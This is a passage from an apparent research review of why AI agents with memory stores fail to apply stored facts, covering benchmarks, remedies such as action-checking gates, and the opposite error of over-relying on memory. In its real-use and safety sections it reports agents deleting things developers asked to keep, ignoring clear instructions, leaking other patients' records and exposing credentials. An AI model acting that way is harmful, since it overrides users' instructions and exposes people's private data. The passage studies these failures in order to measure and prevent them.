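To find out why, the researchers looked at DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.7-Code. Each model attempted each task four times with each memory system and four times without memory. In 231 of 888 comparisons, the model succeeded less often with memory. A script assigned each of these cases to the first stage that went wrong.

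| First stage that went wrong | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The useful history never entered the store | 37 | 16.0 |
| The search chose an unrelated record | 3 | 1.3 |
| The record covered relevant history but had lost the fix or buried it in a transcript | 160 | 69.3 |
| The record was good and the agent still failed | 31 | 13.4 |

*VibeMemBench* counts only the last row as use failures. The third row combines two kinds of loss. In 49 of its 160 cases, the memory system never stored the details of the fix, because it made the fix too general, left no place for it in the record, or kept only the symptom of the bug. In another 80 cases, the record was raw transcript full of command output or instructions from another task. If that text contained the fix, then the fix reached the prompt and the agent didn't act on it, which is a use failure. Counting all 80 this way would raise the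 share of use failures from 13% to 48%.

One record from A-Mem was 334 lines about a different problem in the same project. It led DeepSeek-V4-Pro to edit the wrong part of the code, and the model failed all four attempts at a task it had solved every time without memory. A case like this shows harm from bad context more than failure to use a stored fact.

All of these shares are limited as a measure of availability failures. A case counts only if memory made the result worse, so the model must have solved the task at least once without memory. The count therefore excludes the clearest availability failures, in which an agent needs the stored lesson and fails every time, with or without the memory system.

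The labels are uncertain too. Two LLM judges relabeled the 231 cases and agreed exactly with the script on which histories had never entered the store. They often disagreed on whether a record was unrelated or badly written. The share left for use failures ranges from about 3% to 22%, depending on the judge. All the labels still put most cases in the two middle rows, so the finding that the supplied record is the main problem is more certain than any single percentage.

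### The rates compared

The table compares these results with those from earlier sections. "Before the prompt" means the fact, or a necessary detail of it, didn't reach the model. "After" means it did, but the result was still wrong or the model didn't use the memory. The percentages in different rows have different denominators, so a higher percentage doesn't mean a worse agent.

| Study | Task | Model | Percentage of what | Before the prompt | After |
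|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Direct questions | GPT-5-mini | All questions | 11–46, including details never stored | 4–8 |
| *MemSyco-Bench* | Using, limiting or rejecting a memory | Qwen3-8B | Wrong answers | 38–39 | 61–62, including overuse |
| Shen and colleagues | Filling in tool calls | Qwen2.5 | Wrong tool calls | Largest class | Grows as systems improve |
| *VibeMemBench* | Coding | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.7-Code | Cases where memory lowered success | 17, plus part of the 69 with badly written records | 13, plus part of the same 69 |
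| *Know It, Act on It* | Requests that depend on a preference | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Preferences the model could recall | None, full history in the prompt | About 33 |
| *Keep It InMind* | Requests with a hidden link to a fact | GPT-5-mini | All tasks | 88–99 | 16, with the fact placed in the prompt |
| Shao and colleagues | Direct questions, 400 sessions added | Qwen3, three sizes | All runs | 20–98 for both stages together | Not separated |
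| *MemAudit* | Inferring a user's characteristics | GPT-5.4-mini | Characteristics recovered from the whole store | 19–35 fewer with five search results | Not measured |
| Mishra and Mishra | Acting on a revised value | GPT-4.1-mini | Episodes with the needed values in the prompt | Not applicable | 45 |
| Xu, Li and Xu | Software repairs | GPT-6 Luna | Relevant memories delivered | Not applicable | 51–80 unused, many of them not needed |

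### Why the main loss moves with the task

**Direct questions** are the easiest case for both stages. Once the record is in the prompt, the model only has to restate it, so most failures come from the search.

**Implicit links** lead mostly to delivery failures, as in *Keep It InMind*. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *DynamicMem*, where assistants had to infer a user's habits and preferences from 15 months of activity in 16 simulated apps. They traced over 93% of failures to what the memory system supplied and the rest to the model that wrote the answer. But the users never stated these habits and preferences. A memory system that didn't notice a pattern had nothing to retrieve, so an unknown share of the 93% were failures to form a memory.

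Using a stored fact can be hard despite the low share of use failures on such tasks. *Know It, Act on It* tested this with 1,000 user preferences. It asked each model directly about a preference and, in a separate session, made a request that depended on that preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash received the whole conversation history, so no preference could be lost in a search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but it acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. Models and memory systems did worst on preferences related to health and therapy.

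The true rate of use is probably somewhat higher. A judge passed an answer only if it reflected the preference better than one the same model wrote without memory. If a model suggests an indoor picnic to everyone, its answer to a user with a pollen allergy may not pass, even though the plan suits that user.

The same test shows that even direct recall depends on how the user expressed the fact. With both kinds of preference in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99.3% of those that users had stated outright, but 49.0% of those that appeared only in passing, for instance in an email the user wanted polished. An agent can therefore answer a direct question wrongly because it did not recognize the fact in the text, as well as because it did not store or find it.

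**Updated facts** cause more failures after the search, because it often returns both the old and new versions and the model has to choose between them. Putting the full history in the prompt instead of searching doesn't always solve this. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) examined 400 failed attempts by GPT-5.4-mini to find and place objects with the full history in the prompt. In three of four kinds of task, the most common error was behavior that conflicted with earlier evidence. When objects had moved, the model had trouble replacing the old location with the latest one.

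Actions can fail either when the agent searches for a stored fact or when it uses one. Requests for an action often leave out details that would help the search, and the tool call then needs exact values, sometimes several at once. A wrong value, such as an incorrect refund amount, makes the action wrong, whereas an answer to a question can be partly right. This probably explains why Shen and colleagues found large losses with both ordinary and perfect search.

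These explanations fit the published rates, but no study has tested them by using the same facts, memory store and model in all four kinds of task. The contrast within *MemSyco-Bench*'s analyses comes closest to such a test.

### Which models researchers have tested

The full breakdowns of failures by stage come from tests of models that are small, old or from outside the leading American laboratories. Yuan and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini, and Shen and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024. *VibeMemBench* tested recent open models but left out Claude and GPT models because of their cost.

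Some studies have tested stronger models on a single stage. Besides Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, these models include Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on part of MERIT, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 models in Nakayashiki's experiments on choosing records, and GPT-6 Luna in the software repairs. None of the studies in the table tested the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

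Failure rates can vary widely between models. *MemSyco-Bench* also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. When the prompt contained the whole conversation, Qwen3-8B followed an updated preference in 27.8% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 77.7%. With A-Mem, the figures were 24.0% and 73.4%. Rates of use failure in small models are therefore a poor guide to rates in current ones, at least for updated facts. Search failures should vary less between models, since the answering model usually doesn't control the search.

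### Evidence from real use

None of these studies measured how often a deployed agent with a memory store fails to apply a fact it holds. The nearest evidence comes from coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions from logs that developers had shared publicly. An LLM found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and assigned causes to each.

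"Context loss", in which the agent didn't carry earlier information forward, was a cause in 4.3% of the episodes. That is about 690 episodes, or roughly 3 for every 100 sessions. In one kind of case, the agent deleted something the developer had asked it to preserve. In a much larger group, 36.5%, the agent had clearly received an instruction but didn't follow it. Some of these resemble use failures, although the instruction usually came from the conversation rather than a memory store.

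The 4.3% figure could underestimate or overestimate context loss. Tang and colleagues could detect a failure only if the developer complained about it in the conversation, and they couldn't determine a cause for 26.9% of episodes. The LLM's labels for causes matched those of human experts 72% of the time. Losing context within a session is also a different problem from failing to retrieve a stored fact a week later.

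Calculating a real rate would require knowing how many tasks needed a stored fact and in how many of those the agent applied it, and these logs contain neither number. Developers could estimate both by sampling tasks from their own agents and reading the store, the prompt and the action for each one. Users' privacy makes such data hard to publish, which is the reason Xie and colleagues give for using simulated users.

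## Remedies, and the opposite error of relying on memory too much

A remedy helps only if it fixes the step at which the fact is lost. For example, telling a model to follow its memories more closely does not help when the fact never reaches its prompt.

### Repairs for search, prompt assembly and updated values

When the search misses a fact, a developer can change how it ranks records. Reranking brings modest gains on ordinary questions. Scoring every record for usefulness, as Jetriever does, finds most facts with a hidden link to the request, but it takes more computation as the store grows.

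Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a cheaper usefulness score based on results. For each record, the system counts the tasks that succeeded and the tasks that failed when the search had returned it:

Memory Worth = successes / (successes + failures)

A record with no history scores 0.5. In a simulation with 100 records of known usefulness, the system retrieved eight at random for each task. After 10,000 tasks, the ranking by Memory Worth closely matched the ranking by true usefulness, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). By then the system had retrieved each record about 800 times. A record of an allergy that matters twice a year will never accumulate that much evidence. The score also measures association, not causation, so a useful record scores low if the search returns it mainly for hard tasks. When Simsek simulated this, the correlation fell to about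 −0.33. Memory Worth may help a developer find clutter to delete, but no score based on past retrievals can assess a critical fact that the search keeps missing.

If the search finds a fact but prompt assembly cuts it, the fact needs a permanent place in the prompt. In *Keep It InMind*, an always-visible profile recovered most of the lost facts. A profile has limited room, so it makes sense to reserve it for facts whose omission could do real harm. For values that change, a store that overwrites the old value prevents most of the confusion that MERIT found with embedding search.

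Facts that reach the prompt but go unused need a different remedy. *ContextGuard* (2026) reminds the model of its original instructions, has it write a draft, and then has it audit that draft. The audit lists the constraints and facts it has confirmed, information the draft may have missed, and content that may be wrong. The model then revises the draft, keeping the confirmed parts. This method can only work for facts that are already in the prompt.

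### Checking an action before the agent carries it out

A separate program can make a final check just before the agent acts, comparing the proposed action with the stored constraints. In the deployment example, it would compare the key in the publishing command with the stored key and block the command if they differ. This would catch the mistake whether the search failed to find the record or the model failed to use it.

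No published study appears to have measured such a check on constraints from an agent's own memory store. The closest evidence comes from agents that must follow a company's written policy. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline service desk whose tools carry out any well-formed command, even one the policy forbids. With a low-cost model, 78% of the failures they observed left the airline's data in the wrong state without any error message. The researchers added gates, programs with fixed rules that read the proposed command and the current data before allowing a change. The gates reliably block the violations they have rules for, though the agent may still fail the task. The gates made little difference in a retail version of the test, where the tools already enforced the rules.

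*LEANGUARD* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often a gate would have a command to block. On τ²-bench, which includes the airline tasks, an LLM judge found a policy-breaking command in 9.7% of episodes run without a guard. Examples include canceling a flight that has already departed and canceling a ticket that the policy doesn't allow customers to cancel.

A company's policy is easier to enforce than a user's remark because a programmer can turn the policy into rules in advance. A remark like "never book me an aisle seat" comes up in the middle of a conversation, and an LLM would have to turn it into a rule without distorting it. The check must also find the right constraint, which could bring back the original search problem. This search may be easier, because a proposed action contains more detail than the request did. For example, a publishing command has a field for the deployment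 key, and a draft recipe for macarons lists almond flour, which is much closer to "tree nut allergy" than the word "macarons" is. Nobody seems to have tested whether searching with the draft action finds more of the relevant facts.

The closest test with real memories is of whether the memories behind an action are still true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that the need for a check depends on the action as well as the memory. Suppose a stored shipping address has a 10% chance of being wrong. Declining to ship carries a loss of 5, and a check carries a loss of 1 and is always correct.

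- For routine documents, a wrong delivery costs 2. Shipping without a check has an expected cost of 0.10 × 2 = 0.2, which is less than the price of the check.
- For a valuable item, a wrong delivery costs 500, so shipping without a check costs 50 on average. Checking first costs 1 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.5, because the agent declines whenever the address turns out to be wrong.
- If the check for the valuable item cost more than 4.5, declining at once would be cheaper than checking.

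The program AMV-Guard lists the facts that a proposed action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and runs a check only if the result could change the decision. Its developers tested it with simulated tools, often changing facts after the agent had stored them. Compared with carrying out every proposed action, using AMV-Guard reduced harm from 68.75% of cases to 7.03% and raised task success from 68.23% to 73.91%. Its checks also cost 33.9% less than those of a fixed policy with the same information.

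AMV-Guard could catch an agent about to publish with an outdated key. It would help less with the macaron recipe. It starts from the memories that the search returned and checks whether the action relies on them, but a recipe that overlooks an allergy doesn't rely on any memory of the allergy.

A single instruction may achieve part of the same effect. Nakayashiki's agents checked the critical record because a sentence told them to prefer memories stating a limit on an action they were considering. A control sentence with matched content changed neither the records they chose nor their decisions, so the benefit came from looking for limits, not just from having an extra instruction.

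### An audit with 50 planted facts

A developer can find out which repair an agent needs by running the three checks described earlier on planted facts, much as *Keep It InMind* does:

1. Plant 50 facts, each mentioned once in an ordinary conversation about something else. Use details that the model couldn't guess, and add as many later sessions as the agent would have in real use.
2. Ask for each fact directly, in a new session.
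3. In another new session, give the agent a task that needs the fact but doesn't mention it. Save the search results, the exact text sent to the model, and the action.
4. Repeat the task with the fact inserted in the prompt and little else.

Every test should start from the same saved copy of the store. Otherwise the direct question in step 2 could lead the agent to store the fact a second time, making step 3 easier. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, avoid this by running their test questions on read-only copies. It also helps to run each task once without memory, to find the ones the agent gets right anyway.

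The table shows invented results for four agents. Each number is out of 50.

| Agent | Correct direct answers | Fact in search results | Fact in prompt | Fact applied | Applied when inserted | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 47 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 42 | Usefulness scoring or reranking |
| X | 47 | 41 | 12 | 10 | 42 | A permanent place in the prompt |
| Y | 47 | 42 | 42 | 20 | 42 | Overwriting old values |
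| Z | 47 | 42 | 42 | 17 | 19 | A check before the action |

All four agents would answer well if a user asked what they remembered, but they fail most of the tasks. Agent W's search doesn't find the facts. Agent X's search finds them, but the program cuts most of them before the prompt reaches the model. Agent Y can use a fact presented alone but often fails when other text surrounds it, so the developer should check the saved prompts for outdated values or, if there are none, for other competing text. Agent Z fails even when the fact is clearly visible in the prompt. A more capable model or a check in ordinary software might help, although the evidence for such checks comes from company policies.

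If many direct answers are wrong, the developer should first check whether the facts are in the store, since any that are missing mean the writing step needs repair. Fifty facts are enough to tell 9 from 42, but a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the audit can't show whether a small adjustment helped.

### Old notes that look new

Most of these repairs make an agent use its memory more, which is harmful when the memory is wrong and the rest of the prompt is right. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested this on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all much smaller than current flagship models. In a typical scenario, the prompt contains a current calendar entry that puts a meeting in Room B and a stored note that puts it in Room A, and the model has to choose a room.

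Only the smallest model was often misled by a plain outdated note. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look more believable in steps, for instance by dating it later than the calendar entry. In a separate comparison, they tried two repairs. One labeled each item with its source and date, and the other removed the outdated item.

| Model size (billions) | Followed a plain old note | Followed the most misleading note | Correct, no repair | Correct, items labeled | Correct, old item removed |
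|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19 | 63 | 49 | 79 | 95 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 72 | 43 | 72 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 93 | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 | 41 | 95 | 100 |

The largest model made no mistakes on these tasks without memory, yet it followed the most misleading note every time. Dating a note just one day later than the calendar entry was enough to cause a jump in errors. Larger models read the dates more accurately, which may be why false dates misled them more. A real store could create this problem by accident if, for example, the system rewrites a summary on Thursday and stamps all of it with that date, so that a room that was correct in March looks current. Recording when the user stated each fact would avoid these false dates.

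Placing the old note under a heading that labeled it as notes removed the jump. An instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source helped little and sometimes made the problem worse.

The study also reports that models followed outdated notes in 92–100% of cases in a second set of tasks. Those prompts gave no other information about the answer, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds. The finding about misleading dates is stronger evidence of misplaced trust, but its scenarios were written from templates, and the calendar entry was fixed text rather than the result of a live tool call.

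### Safety risks that grow with the store

An accurate memory can also do harm. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a case with no attacker, in which an office assistant at a medical practice stores notes on one diabetic patient's treatment. When a second diabetic patient asks about medication, the search returns the first patient's notes, which match the question well, and the assistant copies details from them into its reply.

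The team wanted to test whether this gets worse as memory accumulates, but violations can also rise over time for other reasons. In a test on real emails from the energy company Enron, violations rose both for an agent with memory and for one without it, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The team therefore asked the same 40 questions after every 200 interactions, using copies of the store as it stood at each point. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the answer was unsafe, the same model's answer without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved record.

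In the simulated medical practice and university office, the leak rate rose to roughly 30–50% for memory designs that search widely and keep records for a long time. It mostly stayed at 10–20% for a design that keeps only recent exchanges. These rates don't estimate how often leaks happen in real use, because the team chose questions on which at least one design had already failed. On a random set of questions, the rates were lower but showed the same upward trend.

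The design with the fewest violations is also the least able to recall an allergy from last year. A wide search over a long history can retrieve that allergy, but it can also retrieve another patient's treatment. Designs that often retrieve summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieve the original text. In one case, a summarizer combined one employee's £15,000 severance payment and another's £25,000 into a range, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000.

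The team also tested coding agents that keep memory in plain files, using 20 tasks in which a stored workflow could expose a password or key. Exposures increased in all seven combinations of model and platform as the team added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated history. With the longest history, GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in 2 of the 20 tasks (10%) on one platform and 6 (30%) on the other, a difference of only four tasks.

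One proposed safeguard examines the search results before the model answers and predicts whether they will lead to a violation. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the university office. But from the published scores, only about half of its warnings in the medical practice and two-fifths in the university office seem to have been correct. If the system answers without memory after every warning, many false alarms will remove facts that the user needed, causing new availability failures.

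### Relevant records that the agent may not use

*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes relevant records from admissible ones. A record is relevant if it can help answer the request, and admissible if it is also permitted for this user, purpose and time. An old record can be admissible for one question but not another. A canceled departure date shouldn't go into an out-of-office reply, but a user who asks how the timing of a medication has changed needs all the old schedules. If the store overwrote every old value, the agent couldn't answer the medication question, so old versions may need to stay in an archive that the agent searches only for questions about the past.

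The simplest restriction is to search only the current user's records. Across 3,767 questions from two benchmarks, this raised the share of needed records that appeared in the top 20 results from 43.2% to 53.3% and cut the number of similarity calculations by 98.3%. The share could not have fallen, because every needed record belonged to the current user and removing other people's records couldn't lower its rank. Still, the result shows that some restrictions on memory reduce both errors. The method depends on reliable ownership labels, and when researchers removed or swapped 20% of them, the restricted search fell behind unrestricted search on at least one measure.

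The models did poorly when they judged whether records were admissible from the text alone. On 72 test questions, the team measured how many violations GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash could detect while wrongly rejecting no more than 1% of the needed records. GPT-5.6 Sol detected none, and Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly rejected more than 1% at every setting. A filter of this kind would prevent misuse mainly by discarding facts the agent needs.

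The models that wrote the answers were better at not using such records. In 16 invented scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash were no more likely to reveal relevant but inadmissible content when it was in the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed it 15.6 percentage points more often and Claude Opus 5 12.5 points more often, though the increase for Claude Opus 5 could be due to chance.

### How MemCalib measures both errors

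*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures over-use and under-use of memory in the same answer. Each of its 1,500 test questions comes with blocks of memory that contain several separate facts. The benchmark specifies how much influence each fact should have on the answer: none (level 0), a limited supporting role (1), or control over a main conclusion (2). An LLM judge then decides how much influence each fact actually had. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 96.7% of 150 sampled judgments.

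The macaron request can serve as an example. The nut allergy should control the answer, and the user's love of mango should have a limited role. If the answer overlooks the allergy and makes everything about mango, the allergy is two levels too low and the mango one level too high. The scores for a single answer are:

over-use severity = 1 − 0.5^O

under-use severity = 1 − 0.5^U

overall score = 0.5^(O + U)

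O is the total number of levels by which an answer uses memory too much, and U is the total number by which it uses memory too little. With O = 1 and U = 2, over-use severity is 0.5, under-use severity is 0.75, and the overall score is 0.125. A perfect answer has an overall score of 1.

The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one error of each kind for five of the nine models, all tested without extended reasoning.

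| Model | Any over-use | Any under-use | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.3 | 35.8 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.3 | 32.6 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2 | 61.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.2 | 31.1 | 12.2 |

Eight of the nine models over-used memory more often than they under-used it. This doesn't establish that over-use is more common in general, because the balance depends partly on how many of the benchmark's facts the answer should ignore (these can only be over-used) and how many should control it (these can only be under-used). Differences between models are more informative because all nine received the same facts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B under-uses memory about half as often as Qwen3-8B, so it would rank far above the smaller model on a test that counted only missed facts, but it over-uses memory much more often.

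Training can reduce over-use of memory while increasing under-use, or the reverse. Each common method that Cao and colleagues tried had this effect on at least one of three models, compared with the same lightly trained starting versions. Their own method, MemCalib-RL, gives separate rewards for avoiding each error. It also removes facts from the prompt and measures how the probability of each word in the answer changes, then directs the reward or penalty to the words those facts influenced. For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers with any over-use fell from 50.2% to 23.5%, and the share with any under-use from 61.6% to 12.3%. The training and test questions were constructed the same way, so gains elsewhere are likely to be smaller, although the method also did best on a separate benchmark.

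### Matching cases, and who pays for each error

InMind doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings, and neither does an audit that counts only missed facts. Each planted fact therefore needs a second task where the fact looks relevant but shouldn't change what the agent does. If key B is for production, the second task could be a release to a test server that has its own key. For the nut allergy, the user could ask the agent to translate a macaron recipe for a French class. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a program that checks agents' actions against policy, has a similar balance of 24 airline tasks where the agent should refuse and 26 where it should act.

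Suppose one agent applies a stored fact in 45 of 50 tasks that need it, but also in 30 of 50 matching tasks where it is unwanted. A second agent applies the fact in 40 of the tasks that need it and 3 of those that don't. If both kinds of task are equally common, the first agent misses the fact 5 fewer times but makes 27 more unwanted uses, so it is better only if a miss does more than 5.4 times as much harm as an unwanted use. How the two harms compare depends on the agent's job and on who suffers from each error.

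When a medical assistant misses a drug allergy, the patient suffers most of the harm, and the clinician who relied on the assistant may be held responsible. This is a reason to let the assistant use memory freely for a patient's own allergies and current medication. But if it uses another patient's record, it violates the privacy of someone who isn't part of the conversation and may never find out. Strictly limiting whose records the assistant can search addresses that error without hiding the patient's own allergy.

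A coding assistant that forgets a project convention mostly wastes the developer's time, if tests or a reviewer catch the mistake. If it forgets "never modify production", it may harm the company's customers. The harm from relying on memory too much also ranges from minor to serious. Following an outdated workaround wastes an afternoon, while running a stored routine that prints a password can expose the whole company. Most of these errors are easy to reverse before release, so it makes sense to concentrate checks on the few commands whose effects are hard to reverse.

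When a personal assistant fails to use a stored fact, its user usually suffers the consequences, which range from missing out on an aisle seat to having an allergic reaction. Overusing memory often hurts the user too, through needless reminders or a private detail shown at the wrong moment. It can also hurt other people, for example when the assistant mentions a friend's illness in an email to a colleague. Users can at least say which reminders they want about themselves, but the friend has no such control.
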